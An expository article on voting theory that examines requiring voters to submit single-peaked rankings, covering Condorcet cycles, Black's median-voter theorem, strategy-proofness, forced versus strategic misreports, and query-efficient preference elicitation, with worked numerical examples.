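# Requiring voters to report single-peaked preferences: what the group gains and what forced misreports cost

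## Majority voting, Condorcet cycles and single-peaked preferences

Social choice theory studies how a group, such as a committee, an electorate or a household, can get from its members' preferences to one decision. The options it chooses among, such as candidates, budgets or sites for a bus stop, are called alternatives. With two alternatives, the usual method is to choose the one that more people prefer. With three or more, majority preferences can form a cycle, so that whatever the group picks, most of its members would prefer something else. This cannot happen if the members' preferences all have a certain shape, which economists call single-peaked. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (Conitzer, 2014) mentions the idea of requiring voters to report preferences of that shape, whether or not they have them.

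### How majorities can cycle

A ranking is an order of all the alternatives from best to worst, with no ties. The list "a, c, b" stands for the ranking with a first and b last. A ballot is the ranking a voter submits, which may differ from the voter's true ranking. A profile is the list of all the voters' rankings.

Under majority voting, an alternative x beats another alternative y if more than half of the voters rank x above y, regardless of the rest of their ballots. An alternative that beats every other is a Condorcet winner, and one that loses to every other is a Condorcet loser. The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the eighteenth century that a voting rule should elect a Condorcet winner whenever there is one (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, 2022). There can be at most one Condorcet winner, since two would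 have to beat each other.

Suppose five people vote. Two of them rank "a, b, c", two rank "c, b, a" and one ranks "b, a, c". Then b beats both a and c by three votes to two, so b is the Condorcet winner, although only one voter put it first. Alternative c loses to both a and b, so it is the Condorcet loser.

Condorcet also saw that a winner may not exist. Take three voters with these rankings:

- voter 1: a, b, c
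- voter 2: b, c, a
- voter 3: c, a, b

Voters 1 and 3 rank a above b, so a beats b. Voters 1 and 2 rank b above c, so b beats c. Voters 2 and 3 rank c above a, so c beats a. This loop of majority defeats is a Condorcet cycle. Every contest has a clear two-to-one result, and the majority preferences are inconsistent even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

Whichever option the group chooses, two of its three members prefer another: two prefer c to a, two prefer b to c, and two prefer a to b. Voting in rounds produces a winner, but the winner depends on the order of the rounds. If the group votes on a and b first, a wins and then loses to c. If it starts with b and c, the final winner is a, and if it starts with c and a, the final winner is b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes this dependence on the path as one reason for wanting group preferences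 that never cycle.

### Single-peaked rankings

Now suppose that the alternatives lie along a line, as tax rates and thermostat settings do, or candidates who differ only in how far left or right they stand. The axis is the left-to-right order of the alternatives on that line, and the distances between them don't matter. A voter's peak is the alternative the voter likes best. A ranking is single-peaked on the axis if, on each side of the peak, the voter ranks alternatives nearer the peak above those farther away.

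On the axis a, b, c, d, e, the ranking "c, d, b, a, e" is single-peaked. Its peak is c, and the voter ranks b above a on the left and d above e on the right. The ranking "c, d, a, b, e" is not single-peaked, because the voter ranks a above b even though b lies between a and the peak. Alternatives on opposite sides of the peak may come in any order, so a voter with peak c may rank e above b. Elkind and colleagues illustrate a violation with a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20 per cent, followed by 70 and then 40, an order that is possible but that most people would want explained.

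Another test for single-peakedness is easier to use in proofs. A ranking is single-peaked exactly when, among any three alternatives, the one between the other two on the axis is never ranked below both of them. Suppose a ranking is single-peaked. If the middle alternative is the peak, it ranks first. If the peak lies to one side of it, the middle alternative is nearer to the peak than the outer alternative on the other side, and so ranks above it. Conversely, a ranking that is not single-peaked puts some alternative below another that is farther from the peak on the same side. The lower-ranked alternative then lies between the peak and the farther one but ranks below both.

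With three alternatives, a voter's preferences are single-peaked exactly when the voter does not rank the middle alternative last. On the axis a, b, c, the rankings "a, b, c", "b, a, c", "b, c, a" and "c, b, a" are single-peaked, while "a, c, b" and "c, a, b" are not. Conitzer gives the example of an election with a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing candidate, where preferences are single-peaked if nobody ranks the centrist last.

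This condition is mild with three alternatives, where four of the six possible rankings meet it, but it gets stricter quickly as alternatives are added. In a single-peaked ranking, last place must go to one of the two ends of the axis, next-to-last place to one of the two ends of what remains, and so on up to the peak. There are two options at each of these m−1 steps, so 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings of m alternatives are single-peaked. With five alternatives, that is 16 out of 120.

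A profile is single-peaked when all its rankings are single-peaked on the same axis. Any ranking taken alone is single-peaked on some axis, such as the one that lists the alternatives in the voter's own order of preference. The three voters in the cycle above have no common axis, because each of the three alternatives comes last for one of them. Whichever alternative goes in the middle, some voter ranks it last, which single-peakedness rules out. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, suggests checking this axis by axis as an exercise.

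### Black's theorem

The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority preferences never cycle if the number of voters is odd and their rankings are single-peaked on a common axis. The proof needs only the test about middle alternatives.

With an odd number of voters and no ties within rankings, one alternative in every pair beats the other. Any cycle of more than three alternatives therefore contains a cycle of three. Suppose x beats y and y beats z in such a cycle. If z beats x, these three alternatives form a cycle. If x beats z, removing y leaves a cycle with one fewer member. Repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three.

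Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. We can name the alternatives so that y is in the middle on the axis, because the loop has no natural starting point. More than half of the voters rank z above x, and more than half rank x above y. These two majorities must share at least one voter, who ranks z above x and x above y. That voter ranks y below both x and z, which no single-peaked voter does, so the cycle cannot exist.

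Since majorities never cycle and every pair has a winner, the majority contests rank all the alternatives in a single order, with a Condorcet winner at the top and a Condorcet loser at the bottom. That order need not match any voter's own ranking. Elkind and colleagues give an example with three voters on the axis a, b, c, d, who rank "a, b, c, d", "b, c, d, a" and "c, b, a, d". The majority order is "b, c, a, d", which is still single-peaked on the same axis. They show that the majority order is always single-peaked on the voters' axis when the number of voters is odd.

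Black also identified the winner. If the voters are lined up from left to right by their peaks, the peak of the middle voter, or median peak, is the Condorcet winner. Every voter whose peak is at or to the right of the median peak prefers it to any alternative on its left, and these voters are more than half of the group. The same argument, in mirror image, applies to alternatives on the right. In the five-voter example above, the peaks are a, a, b, c and c, so the median is b, which won both of its contests. Black had committees in mind, and in his terms, as Vlek reports in *Duncan Black*, the committee will adopt the median motion.

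With an even number of voters, majority comparisons can tie, and the results may then not form a ranking, even one that allows ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two voters, who rank "c, a, b" and "b, c, a", both single-peaked on the axis b, c, a. Here a ties with b and b ties with c, yet both voters prefer c to a. Strict majority defeats still never form a loop. An organiser who wants a full ranking can add a phantom voter, a fixed single-peaked ballot that belongs to nobody, to make the number of voters odd.

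### The two impossibility theorems

Black's theorem would matter less if another voting rule worked well for every profile, but two famous results largely rule this out. In work published in 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow considered procedures that turn every possible profile into a group ranking, follow the voters whenever they all prefer one alternative to another, and decide between any two alternatives by looking only at how voters rank those two. He proved that, with three or more alternatives, every such procedure has a dictator, one fixed voter whose preferences the group ranking always follows.

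Single-peakedness relaxes Arrow's requirement that the procedure work for every possible profile. His other conditions can all stand. If the procedure has to deal only with single-peaked profiles of an odd number of voters, majority voting always yields a ranking, respects unanimity and compares two alternatives at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it also has no dictator, provided the profiles are varied enough that no one voter is the median in all of them.

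A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a better outcome by reporting a false ranking. Suppose there are three or more alternatives, all of which can win, and a rule picks a single winner from every possible profile. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that such a rule is strategy-proof only if it always elects the favourite of one fixed voter.

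Single-peakedness again relaxes the requirement that the rule handle every profile. It limits both the rankings that voters may truly have and the false ones they may submit. Some rules are strategy-proof under this restriction, but others are not, as an example in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) shows. Three voters rank "a, b, c", "b, a, c" and "c, b, a", and the alternative with the most first places wins, with ties going to the earlier letter. Each alternative has one first place, so a wins, which is the worst result for the third voter. By reporting "b, c, a" instead, the third voter gets b elected. All of these rankings, including the false one, are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c.

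### The median rule

The median rule, which Black's theorem suggests, does work. Each voter reports a peak, and the median of the reported peaks wins. In Grossi's example, this rule elects b straight away.

Suppose five housemates must agree on a thermostat setting, and their peaks are 17, 18, 20, 21 and 23 degrees. The median is 20, so the housemate who wants 20 has nothing to gain by lying. The one who wants 18 would like a lower result, but reporting 17, or even 5, leaves the median at 20. This housemate can move the median only by reporting something above 20, which raises it further from 18. Similarly, housemates who want a warmer house can't raise the median by reporting a higher number, and a report low enough to move it makes the room colder.

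The argument holds whatever the other housemates report, so each housemate can safely be honest without guessing what the others will say. Averaging the reports lacks this property. The average of the five peaks is 19.8, and the housemate who wants 23 could raise it to 21.2 by asking for 30.

Some variants of the median rule are just as resistant to manipulation. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified all the rules that take only peaks as reports, treat voters alike, never choose an alternative when there is another that everyone prefers, and are strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked. With n voters, each of these rules is equivalent to adding n−1 fixed ballots to the reported peaks and taking the median of them all. For the five housemates, two fixed ballots at each end of the scale give the ordinary median, while four at the cold end make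 the lowest reported peak win. Moulin concluded that, where preferences are single-peaked, there is little sense in objecting to the median or one of these variants.

The proof that voters do best by reporting honestly uses their true rankings in one step, where it assumes that a voter is worse off when the median moves away from their peak. This is always true for a single-peaked voter. But suppose the housemate whose favourite is 17 degrees prefers 21 to 20. Honestly reporting 17 gives a median of 20, and reporting 21 gives a median of 21, so this housemate does better by lying.

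## What the requirement is and what the group gains from it

Under the ballot requirement, the organiser of a vote fixes an axis and accepts only rankings that are single-peaked on it. The organiser cannot control what voters prefer, so a voter whose true ranking is not single-peaked on that axis must submit a different one or abstain.

### Conitzer's proposal

Conitzer's 2009 article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* is about learning voters' rankings by asking them only a few questions. Conitzer discusses the ballot requirement twice, in a few sentences each time.

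Conitzer considers single-peaked preferences more likely in votes on budgets than in elections, because amounts of money have a natural order, while the left-right spectrum only approximates what divides candidates. Even where preferences may not be single-peaked, he writes, an organiser could require voters to report single-peaked ones. He calls the merits of this "somewhat debatable", because some voters would have to misreport their preferences. The requirement would prevent Condorcet cycles, "at least in the reported preferences", and give a natural group ranking.

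Conitzer also discusses electorates that are almost single-peaked. A few voters might, for example, rank a friend highly despite the friend's politics. Cycles can then occur again, and voters may again gain by lying. If the organiser knows the axis, a simple solution is to require single-peaked ballots, though this forces the voters who don't fit "to manipulate, by definition". Conitzer compares the requirement with limits on bids in auctions and mentions the argument that it would make voters ignore candidates' charisma. He considers a precise analysis beyond the article's scope.

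### Restricting preferences and restricting ballots

Most theorists who write about single-peakedness assume that voters' true rankings have this shape. Such assumptions can be reasonable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people dividing a pie each care only about the size of their own slice, so their voting rule need not handle someone who wants a smaller one. Arrow viewed single-peakedness this way too, according to *Arrow on domain conditions* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2019). He saw it as a similarity between voters, who judge the alternatives along a common dimension even if they rank them differently.

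Assuming that voters' preferences are single-peaked places no restriction on their ballots, but if the assumption is false, Black's theorem does not apply. The ballot requirement makes every ballot single-peaked whatever the voters' true rankings, but voters whose true rankings are not single-peaked have to misreport them.

An organiser could instead try to make the assumption true. One way, which Conitzer mentions but calls debatable, is to choose alternatives over which preferences are likely to be single-peaked. Another is to have voters discuss the issue first. List, Luskin and colleagues (*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, 2012) compared preferences before and after Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of citizens discusses an issue, and found that preferences moved closer to single-peakedness. Rafiee Rad and Roy (*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness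 and Coherent Aggregation*, 2021) question whether deliberation always improves group preferences. Neither method guarantees single-peaked ballots, but both leave voters free to submit their true rankings.

### Where the axis comes from

The organiser has to fix the axis before anyone votes, so that each ballot passes or fails on its own. In the three-voter cycle of "a, b, c", "b, c, a" and "c, a, b", any two of the ballots share an axis, but all three do not. If the organiser accepted any set of ballots that fit some common axis, whichever of these came last would have to be rejected. Elkind and colleagues add that without a fixed axis, voters could change the axis by submitting false ballots.

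When the alternatives are numbers, their numerical order gives the axis. For other alternatives, *Single-peaked consistency and its complexity* (Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk, 2008) gives a fast method for finding an axis from a sample of rankings. Last-ranked alternatives belong at the ends of the axis, so the method places them first and works inwards until it reaches a full axis or a contradiction.

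But the sample may be consistent with several axes. A single ranking of ten alternatives is single-peaked on 512 axes, counting mirror images separately, and the organiser's choice among them can affect the outcome. With three alternatives, nobody may rank the middle one last, so with an odd number of voters it can never come last in the majority order. Conitzer warns that if the organiser supplies the axis, voters may suspect the organiser of influencing the outcome.

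### Forced and strategic misreports

A voter makes a forced misreport when the requirement rules out their true ranking. On the axis a, b, c, for example, a voter whose true ranking is "a, c, b" cannot submit it, and all four accepted ballots are false for this voter. The word "manipulate" usually describes voters who lie to get a better result, but a voter forced to misreport may have no such aim.

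A strategic misreport is a false ballot that a voter casts to get a better outcome when they could have cast a truthful one. In Grossi's example, the voter misreported strategically by falsely ranking b first, which got b elected.

A strategy-proof rule removes the motive for strategic misreports, but it cannot prevent forced ones, because those arise before anyone counts the ballots. A misreport can also be both forced and strategic, since a voter who has to submit a false ballot may choose the one that produces the result they like best.

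### How an organiser can impose it

The most visible way to enforce the requirement is to collect full rankings and check each one. Each alternative after the first must lie next to the block of alternatives ranked above it. On the axis a, b, c, d, e, the ballot "c, d, a, b, e" fails at third place because a is not next to c and d; only b or e could come third. The organiser can return the ballot, and the voter decides how to repair it.

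An organiser who needs only a winner can also ask voters just for their peaks and apply the median rule. Every voter can name a peak truthfully, whatever the rest of their ranking looks like. But the organiser still relies on single-peakedness when interpreting the answers. To call the median the majority's choice, the organiser must assume, for instance, that a housemate who names 17 degrees prefers 20 to 21, which may be false.

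Peaks alone do not determine the majority order below the winner. If three voters have their peaks at a, b and c respectively on the axis a, b, c, then b wins, but the runner-up depends on whether the voter with peak b prefers a or c.

Finally, the organiser can ask each voter questions such as "do you prefer x to y?" and fill in the rest of the ranking by assuming it is single-peaked. This questionnaire can record only single-peaked rankings, so no voter has a ballot rejected, and some may not know that the restriction exists.

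### A majority order without cycles

The proof of Black's theorem uses only the rankings voters report, whether or not they are sincere. With an odd number of single-peaked ballots, the reported majority relation is therefore a ranking, and the order of the pairwise votes cannot change the winner. Conitzer points out that the full ranking also gives the group its next choice if some alternatives later turn out to be infeasible.

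All this holds only for the reported preferences. Suppose the three voters of the cycle vote under the requirement, on the axis a, b, c. Voters 1 and 2 can submit their true rankings, "a, b, c" and "b, c, a". Voter 3's true ranking, "c, a, b", is not single-peaked on this axis, so voter 3 submits "c, b, a" instead. On the ballots, b beats both a and c, and c beats a, so the majority order is "b, c, a". But voters 1 and 3 still prefer a to b, so the true preferences still form a cycle. The false ballot removed it from the reported preferences by reversing the contest between a and b.

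The requirement gives the group a definite result without an extra rule for breaking cycles. If every voter's true ranking is single-peaked, honest voters notice no difference, and the requirement's only effect is to stop strategic ballots from creating a false cycle.

### Fewer questions for each voter

The requirement can also save voters work. Without it, ten alternatives have 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings. There are at most 2^21, or about 2.1 million, ways to answer 21 questions of the form "do you prefer x to y?", which is too few to distinguish all the rankings. Any method that asks only such questions therefore needs at least 22 of them for some voters.

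Conitzer shows how to do better when the ranking is single-peaked on a known axis. For example, a thermostat might have ten settings, from 16 to 25 degrees, and a housemate might rank them 19, 20, 18, 21, 22, 17, 23, 16, 24, 25. The organiser proceeds as follows.

1. The organiser asks about the two middle settings, 20 and 21. The housemate prefers 20. If the peak were 21 or higher, 21 would be nearer to it and rank above 20, so the peak must be 20 or lower.
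2. Five settings remain, and the organiser asks about 18 and 19. The housemate prefers 19, so the peak is 19 or 20.
3. The organiser asks about these two and learns that the peak is 19.
4. Second place must go to a neighbour of the peak, so the organiser asks about 18 and 20. The housemate prefers 20, which takes second place.
5. The organiser keeps comparing the nearest unranked settings on either side, next 18 and 21, until one side runs out. Here that happens when 16 takes eighth place. Then 24 and 25 follow in that order without another question.

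This housemate answers ten questions. In general, with m alternatives, finding the peak takes at most ⌈log₂ m⌉ comparisons (log₂ m rounded up). Each later comparison places one of the remaining m − 1 alternatives, and the last needs no comparison, so ranking them takes at most m − 2 more. The total is at most m − 2 + ⌈log₂ m⌉, or 12 for ten alternatives.

Elkind and colleagues describe a method that needs only m − 1 comparisons. The organiser asks which of the two alternatives at the ends of the axis the voter likes less, ranks it last, and repeats this with the remaining alternatives. No method has a better worst case, because it takes m − 1 answers to tell 2^(m−1) rankings apart. But this method finds the peak last. An organiser who only wants the winner can instead use Conitzer's method, which finds the peak first, and stop after at most four questions when there are ten alternatives.

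The table shows how many comparisons one voter may have to answer in the worst case.

| Alternatives | Any ranking, at least | Single-peaked ranking, Conitzer's method, at most | Single-peaked ranking, starting from the ends | Peak only, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 22 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| 20 | 62 | 23 | 19 | 5 |
| 100 | 525 | 105 | 99 | 7 |

If the organiser wants the majority order but not each voter's ranking, the whole group can answer the questions together. Escoffier and colleagues propose a procedure in which voters first name their peaks, and the median peak takes first place. The group then votes on which of that peak's two neighbours takes second place and continues outwards, with m − 2 votes in all. This works because the majority order is single-peaked. The drawback is that everyone has to stay until the end, whereas Conitzer's method questions one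 voter at a time, and each voter can leave after answering.

The savings depend on knowing the axis. Conitzer also offers a method for an organiser who knows one other voter's ranking but not the axis. It needs at most 4m − 6 comparisons for m alternatives. For ten alternatives that limit is 34, which is more than ordinary sorting needs, so the method guarantees a saving only when there are many more alternatives.

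### When the questionnaire gets a voter wrong

A quick questionnaire can badly misrecord a voter whose ranking is not single-peaked. Conitzer gives an example with eight candidates, from a1 on the far left to a8 on the far right. A left-wing voter ranks them from left to right, but puts a5, a friend, just ahead of a4. The first question is whether the voter prefers a4 or a5. The voter truthfully answers a5, so the search for the peak never returns to the left half. The organiser records the ranking "a5, a4, a3, a2, a1, a6, a7, a8", which puts the voter's favourite, a1, in fifth place.

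Nine of the 28 pairs of candidates are now in the wrong order. If the voter had filled in a full ranking, swapping a4 and a5 would have met the requirement with only one pair in the wrong order.

Starting from the ends would record that better ballot. This method rules an alternative out of first place only when it loses a comparison. A voter's favourite never loses one, so honest answers always put the true favourite first, but the rest of the ranking can still be wrong. Suppose another voter likes a8 best but ranks the others from left to right. At every step this voter prefers a8 to the alternative at the left end, so the organiser records "a8, a7, a6, a5, a4, a3, a2, a1", with 21 of the 28 pairs in the wrong order.

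To catch such errors, Conitzer suggests asking the voter about each neighbouring pair in the recorded ranking and falling back on ordinary sorting if an answer disagrees with it. For ten alternatives, the check can add as many as nine questions to the original 12, making 21, almost as many as the 22 for ordinary sorting. An organiser who requires single-peaked ballots can skip the check and ask fewer questions, but voters whose preferences are not single-peaked are then forced to misreport them and may never notice.

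### Easier counting

Some voting rules are hard to compute. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that agrees with the ballots on the most pairs of alternatives, counted across all ballots. The Dodgson rule, which Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed in 1876, elects the alternative that could become the Condorcet winner with the fewest swaps of neighbouring alternatives on the ballots. Finding the winner under either rule is NP-hard, so no known method always finds it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the election.

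Cycles cause much of the difficulty. In a cycle of three, any Kemeny ranking has to go against at least one of the majorities. When many cycles overlap, it is hard to work out which majorities to overrule so that the ranking disagrees least with the ballots. If the majority relation is itself a ranking, it sides with the majority on every pair, so no other ranking can agree more with the ballots. With ten alternatives, the organiser can then find the Kemeny ranking by counting 45 pairwise contests instead of searching through 3.6 million rankings. The Dodgson rule also becomes easy, because a Condorcet winner needs no swaps.

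Brandt, Brill and colleagues (2010), in *Bypassing Combinatorial Protections*, proved that single-peaked ballots make winners under both rules computable in polynomial time, whether the number of voters is odd or even. The Dodgson rule takes more work when the number is even, because there may be no Condorcet winner. Their algorithm for this case uses only a small set of simple swaps on at most two ballots.

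For choosing a single winner, this gain adds little to Black's theorem. With an odd number of voters, the Kemeny and Dodgson rules both elect the median peak, so the organiser can find the winner with the median rule alone.

The group gains more when it elects a committee. Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, each voter scores a committee by their favorite member of it, and the committee with the highest total score wins. Finding that committee is also NP-hard in general. For single-peaked ballots, Elkind and colleagues describe a method that builds the committee from left to right along the axis. When a new member joins on the right, the method only has to compare that member with the previous rightmost one. A voter who prefers a member further left to the previous rightmost one cannot like the newcomer even more, because the previous rightmost member would then lie between two alternatives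 the voter prefers to it, which a single-peaked ballot does not allow. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten alternatives out of a hundred, but with 1,000 voters this method takes on the order of ten million steps.

Such a method can return the wrong committee if even one ballot is not single-peaked. An organiser avoids this risk by requiring single-peaked ballots rather than merely assuming that voters' preferences are single-peaked.

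Easier computation also helps attackers. Some researchers had hoped NP-hardness would protect elections, because a briber with a limited budget might be unable to work out which votes to buy. Brandt and colleagues show that many of these problems, including bribery in Kemeny elections, become solvable in polynomial time when ballots are single-peaked. The group gives up only weak protection, though, since NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and working out which votes to buy may be easy in a typical election.

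## How restricted ballots stop voters from creating a false cycle

The ballot requirement is useful even when every voter's true ranking is single-peaked. With an odd number of voters, honest ballots then always produce a Condorcet winner. But a voter who may submit any ranking can report one that is not single-peaked and create a cycle that the true preferences do not contain. The voter gains from this if the group's way of settling cycles selects an option they prefer to the honest winner.

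### A cycle from one false ballot

Take the axis x, y, z and three voters whose true rankings are all single-peaked on it:

- voter 1: y, x, z
- voter 2: z, y, x
- voter 3: x, y, z

On honest ballots, voters 1 and 2 rank y above x, and voters 1 and 3 rank y above z. So y, voter 3's second choice, beats both and wins.

Suppose the group elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the Borda count. With three alternatives, each ballot gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its last. Ties go to x.

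Voter 3 now reports "x, z, y", pushing y to the bottom, so z now beats y by two votes to one. Since y still beats x and x still beats z, the ballots form a cycle, and the group turns to the Borda count. Alternative x gets one point from voter 1 and two from voter 3, y gets two from voter 1 and one from voter 2, and z gets two from voter 2 and one from voter 3. All three have 3 points, and the tie-break picks x, voter 3's favourite.

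The table shows what each of the six possible ballots would bring voter 3 if the other two vote honestly.

| Voter 3's ballot | Single-peaked on x, y, z? | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z (true) | yes | y |
| y, x, z | yes | y |
| y, z, x | yes | y |
| z, y, x | yes | z |
| x, z, y | no | x |
| z, x, y | no | z |

Voter 3 cannot get a better outcome than y by submitting any of the four single-peaked ballots. The only ballot that would produce a better outcome ranks the middle alternative last, so the requirement rules it out.

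Voter 3 needs good information for the lie to work. If voter 1's ranking were "y, z, x" instead, y would still win on honest ballots, but the same lie would make z the Condorcet winner, the worst result for voter 3. Voter 2 could also anticipate the lie and falsely report "y, z, x" to stop x. Then two of the three ballots would put y first, and y would win. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, count the need to predict other voters' behavior as a drawback of strategic voting in its own right, because working out one's own preferences is hard enough without having to work out everyone else's preferences and strategies too.

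### Why a lie needs a cycle

The example is typical of majority voting. Suppose y is the Condorcet winner on honest ballots, and a group of voters who all prefer w to y misreport their rankings so that w becomes the Condorcet winner. More than half of the ballots now rank w above y. The honest voters who cast these ballots prefer w to y, and so do all those who misreported. So more than half of the voters truly prefer w to y, which contradicts the assumption that y is the Condorcet winner on honest ballots.

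This argument from Dasgupta and Maskin requires only that a Condorcet winner still exists after the lie, so it does not depend on single-peakedness. Under majority voting, voters can therefore gain by lying only if their false ballots leave the group without a Condorcet winner, and an odd number of single-peaked ballots always has one. Dasgupta and Maskin prove more generally that majority rule is strategy-proof, even against coalitions, if both true rankings and false reports must come from a set of rankings that contains no Condorcet cycle.

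They find the single-peaked case implicit in Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson's 1961 article *Stability in Voting*. *Strategy-proofness and single-peakedness* (Blin and Satterthwaite, 1976) cites the same article.

Their version of strategy-proofness also covers every smaller set of alternatives the group might have to choose from. If y wins but proves infeasible, the group can move to the majority winner among the rest, and voters still had no reason to lie on their original ballots. The requirement therefore protects the whole majority order, including the group's second and third choices.

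### Settling the cycle by lot

Voter 3's lie works because the tie-break favours x. An organiser might therefore leave the ballots unrestricted and change how the group settles cycles. Dasgupta and Maskin consider choosing at random from the Smith set, the smallest group of alternatives that each beat every alternative outside it. Voter 3's lie puts all three alternatives in the Smith set, so it replaces a certain win for y with a one-in-three chance each for x, y and z.

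They prove that this rule deters lies whenever the true rankings come from a set without Condorcet cycles, even if voters may report anything. But they count a voter as deterred if the lie brings any chance of a worse result, and a voter who weighs the odds may still lie. If voter 3 values x at 10, y at 3 and z at 0, the lottery is worth about 4.3 on average, more than y, so the lie is a good bet. The ballot requirement stops voters who would take that gamble as well as the cautious voters whom the lottery deters.

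### Rules that ask only for peaks

In the setting that Moulin studied in 1980, voters can't report a false cycle because they report only their peaks. The median would be y if voter 3 named x or y, and z if voter 3 named z. Moulin's variants of the median rule, which add fixed ballots often called phantoms, also prevent false cycles.

Every rule that meets Moulin's conditions can be written as a median of this kind. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) derives this roughly as follows.

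Suppose a thermostat runs from 16 to 25 degrees, the result is 20, and one housemate's peak is 18. The rule uses only the peak from this housemate's ranking, so it has to discourage lying for every single-peaked ranking with that peak. If another report could bring the result down to 16, a housemate who likes 18 best and prefers 16 to 20 would lie. The same is true of any other setting below 20, because some single-peaked ranking with peak 18 ranks it higher than 20. So no report from this housemate can lower the result.

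If the housemate reports 16 instead of 18, the result can't fall, for the reason just given. It can't rise either, since a housemate whose true peak was 16 would then gain by reporting 18, so it stays at 20. By the same argument, moving every peak below the result to the cold end and every peak above it to the warm end wouldn't change the result. So if the result isn't anyone's peak, it depends only on how many voters are on each side.

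When n voters count equally and each reports one end of the scale, there are n+1 possible splits, from nobody at the warm end to everybody. The rule's results for these splits are its phantoms. When everybody reports the same end, the rule has to choose that end, so two of the phantoms are at opposite ends of the scale and cancel out when the organiser takes the median. The other n−1 phantoms are the fixed ballots in Moulin's theorem.

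The choice of phantoms can greatly change the result. Suppose five people divide a budget between parks and roads. Two want to spend all of it on parks, and three want to spend all of it on roads. The plain median gives parks nothing. With phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent, the nine numbers are 0, 0, 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 and 100. Their median gives parks 40 per cent, which matches the share of people who support parks. If one of the three opponents wanted to give parks 30 per cent instead of nothing, the result would still be 40, and that person could not lower it by falsely reporting 0. Jennings and colleagues prove that evenly spaced phantoms give the only strategy-proof rule that is proportional in this sense.

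Elkind and colleagues add that rules which resist lies by individuals in this setting also resist lies by groups.

Voters may still not see that honesty is safe. A stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness, requires the worst possible result of honesty to be at least as good as the best possible result of a lie. The median fails it. A housemate who wants 18 and says so gets 25 if everyone else says 25, but the same housemate could falsely say 20 and get 18 if everyone else says 18. It is a mistake to compare these cases, because the other reports differ, but an easy one to make. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) shows that, among rules that follow unanimous votes, only combinations of the lowest peak, the highest peak and dictatorship meet the stricter standard. An organiser who uses the median should probably explain to voters why honesty is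 safe.

### Why the axis has to be fixed

All these results assume that the organiser knows the axis. In *Manipulation and Single‐Peakedness*, Penn, Patty and Gailmard (2011) consider voters whose rankings are single-peaked on some unspecified axis. They prove that no nondictatorial institution then makes truth-telling a dominant strategy equilibrium, in which each voter's honest report is best for them whatever the others do. They also prove that an institution no coalition can manipulate must be dictatorial.

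The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem suggests why. Any ranking taken alone is single-peaked on some axis, so an organiser who hasn't fixed an axis has no grounds for rejecting any particular ballot, and the rule needs an outcome for every combination of ballots, including those that form cycles. Honesty is a dominant strategy only if it is best for a voter with any ranking, whatever ballots the others cast, sincere or not. A rule that achieved this would be strategy-proof with no restriction on rankings. If three or more alternatives can win, the theorem implies that such a rule has a dictator.

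With two voters and three alternatives, assuming that preferences are single-peaked on some unspecified axis rules out no pair of rankings. Two voters can rank at most two different alternatives last, so there is always an alternative that neither ranks last, and it can go in the middle of the axis.

With three voters, the assumption excludes some profiles but doesn't help the organiser identify a liar. In the example, the organiser receives "y, x, z", "z, y, x" and "x, z, y", and can see that these ballots have no common axis, although any two of them do. The middle alternative on that axis is y if the third voter's ballot is removed, x if the second's is, and z if the first's is, so the organiser can't tell from the ballots which voter lied. If the organiser announces the axis x, y, z beforehand, only voter 3's ballot is inconsistent with it.

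Dasgupta and Maskin's lottery uses no axis and has no dictator, but it isn't a counterexample because it meets only a weaker condition. Honesty is not a dominant strategy for a voter who would accept the gamble, such as the one who values x at 10 and y at 3.

Penn and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of real lawmaking systems give people an incentive to misreport their preferences, even when policy varies along a single dimension. To avoid that incentive, the rules must set an order for the policies along an axis, which gives power to whoever chooses the axis.

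### What the requirement adds

These results make a good case for fixing an axis but a weaker one for restricting ballots, because the organiser can use the axis in the count instead. Voters could submit any rankings, and the organiser could elect the median of their first choices. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (2022) defines the median rule this way, for all possible rankings, and notes that it is strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked. In the example, voter 3's false ballot would then count as a vote for x, and y would still win.

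So if the group needs only a winner, it can prevent this kind of manipulation without rejecting any ballots. Requiring single-peaked ballots also protects the rest of the majority order. With open ballots, the voters' lower rankings can still form a cycle, true or false, and if the winner drops out, the organiser has to take the median again among the remaining alternatives. This works only if the organiser reads each voter's new first place from the ballot, and a voter who expected that could have reason to report the lower places honestly anyway. Open ballots don't guarantee that the pairwise majorities agree with the result, and in the example two of the three ballots rank z above the winner y.

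The requirement also gives much less protection when the group uses a rule that doesn't follow the results of majority contests. Suppose five voters use the Borda count alone, with ties going to x, and every ballot must be single-peaked on the axis x, y, z. Three voters rank "x, y, z", one ranks "y, x, z" and one ranks "y, z, x". x and y tie at 7 points, so x wins. The fourth voter can instead report "y, z, x", which the organiser must accept because it is also single-peaked. Neither the true ballots nor the reported ones produce a majority cycle, but the lie takes a point from x, and y wins by 7 to 6 even though three of the five voters put x first.

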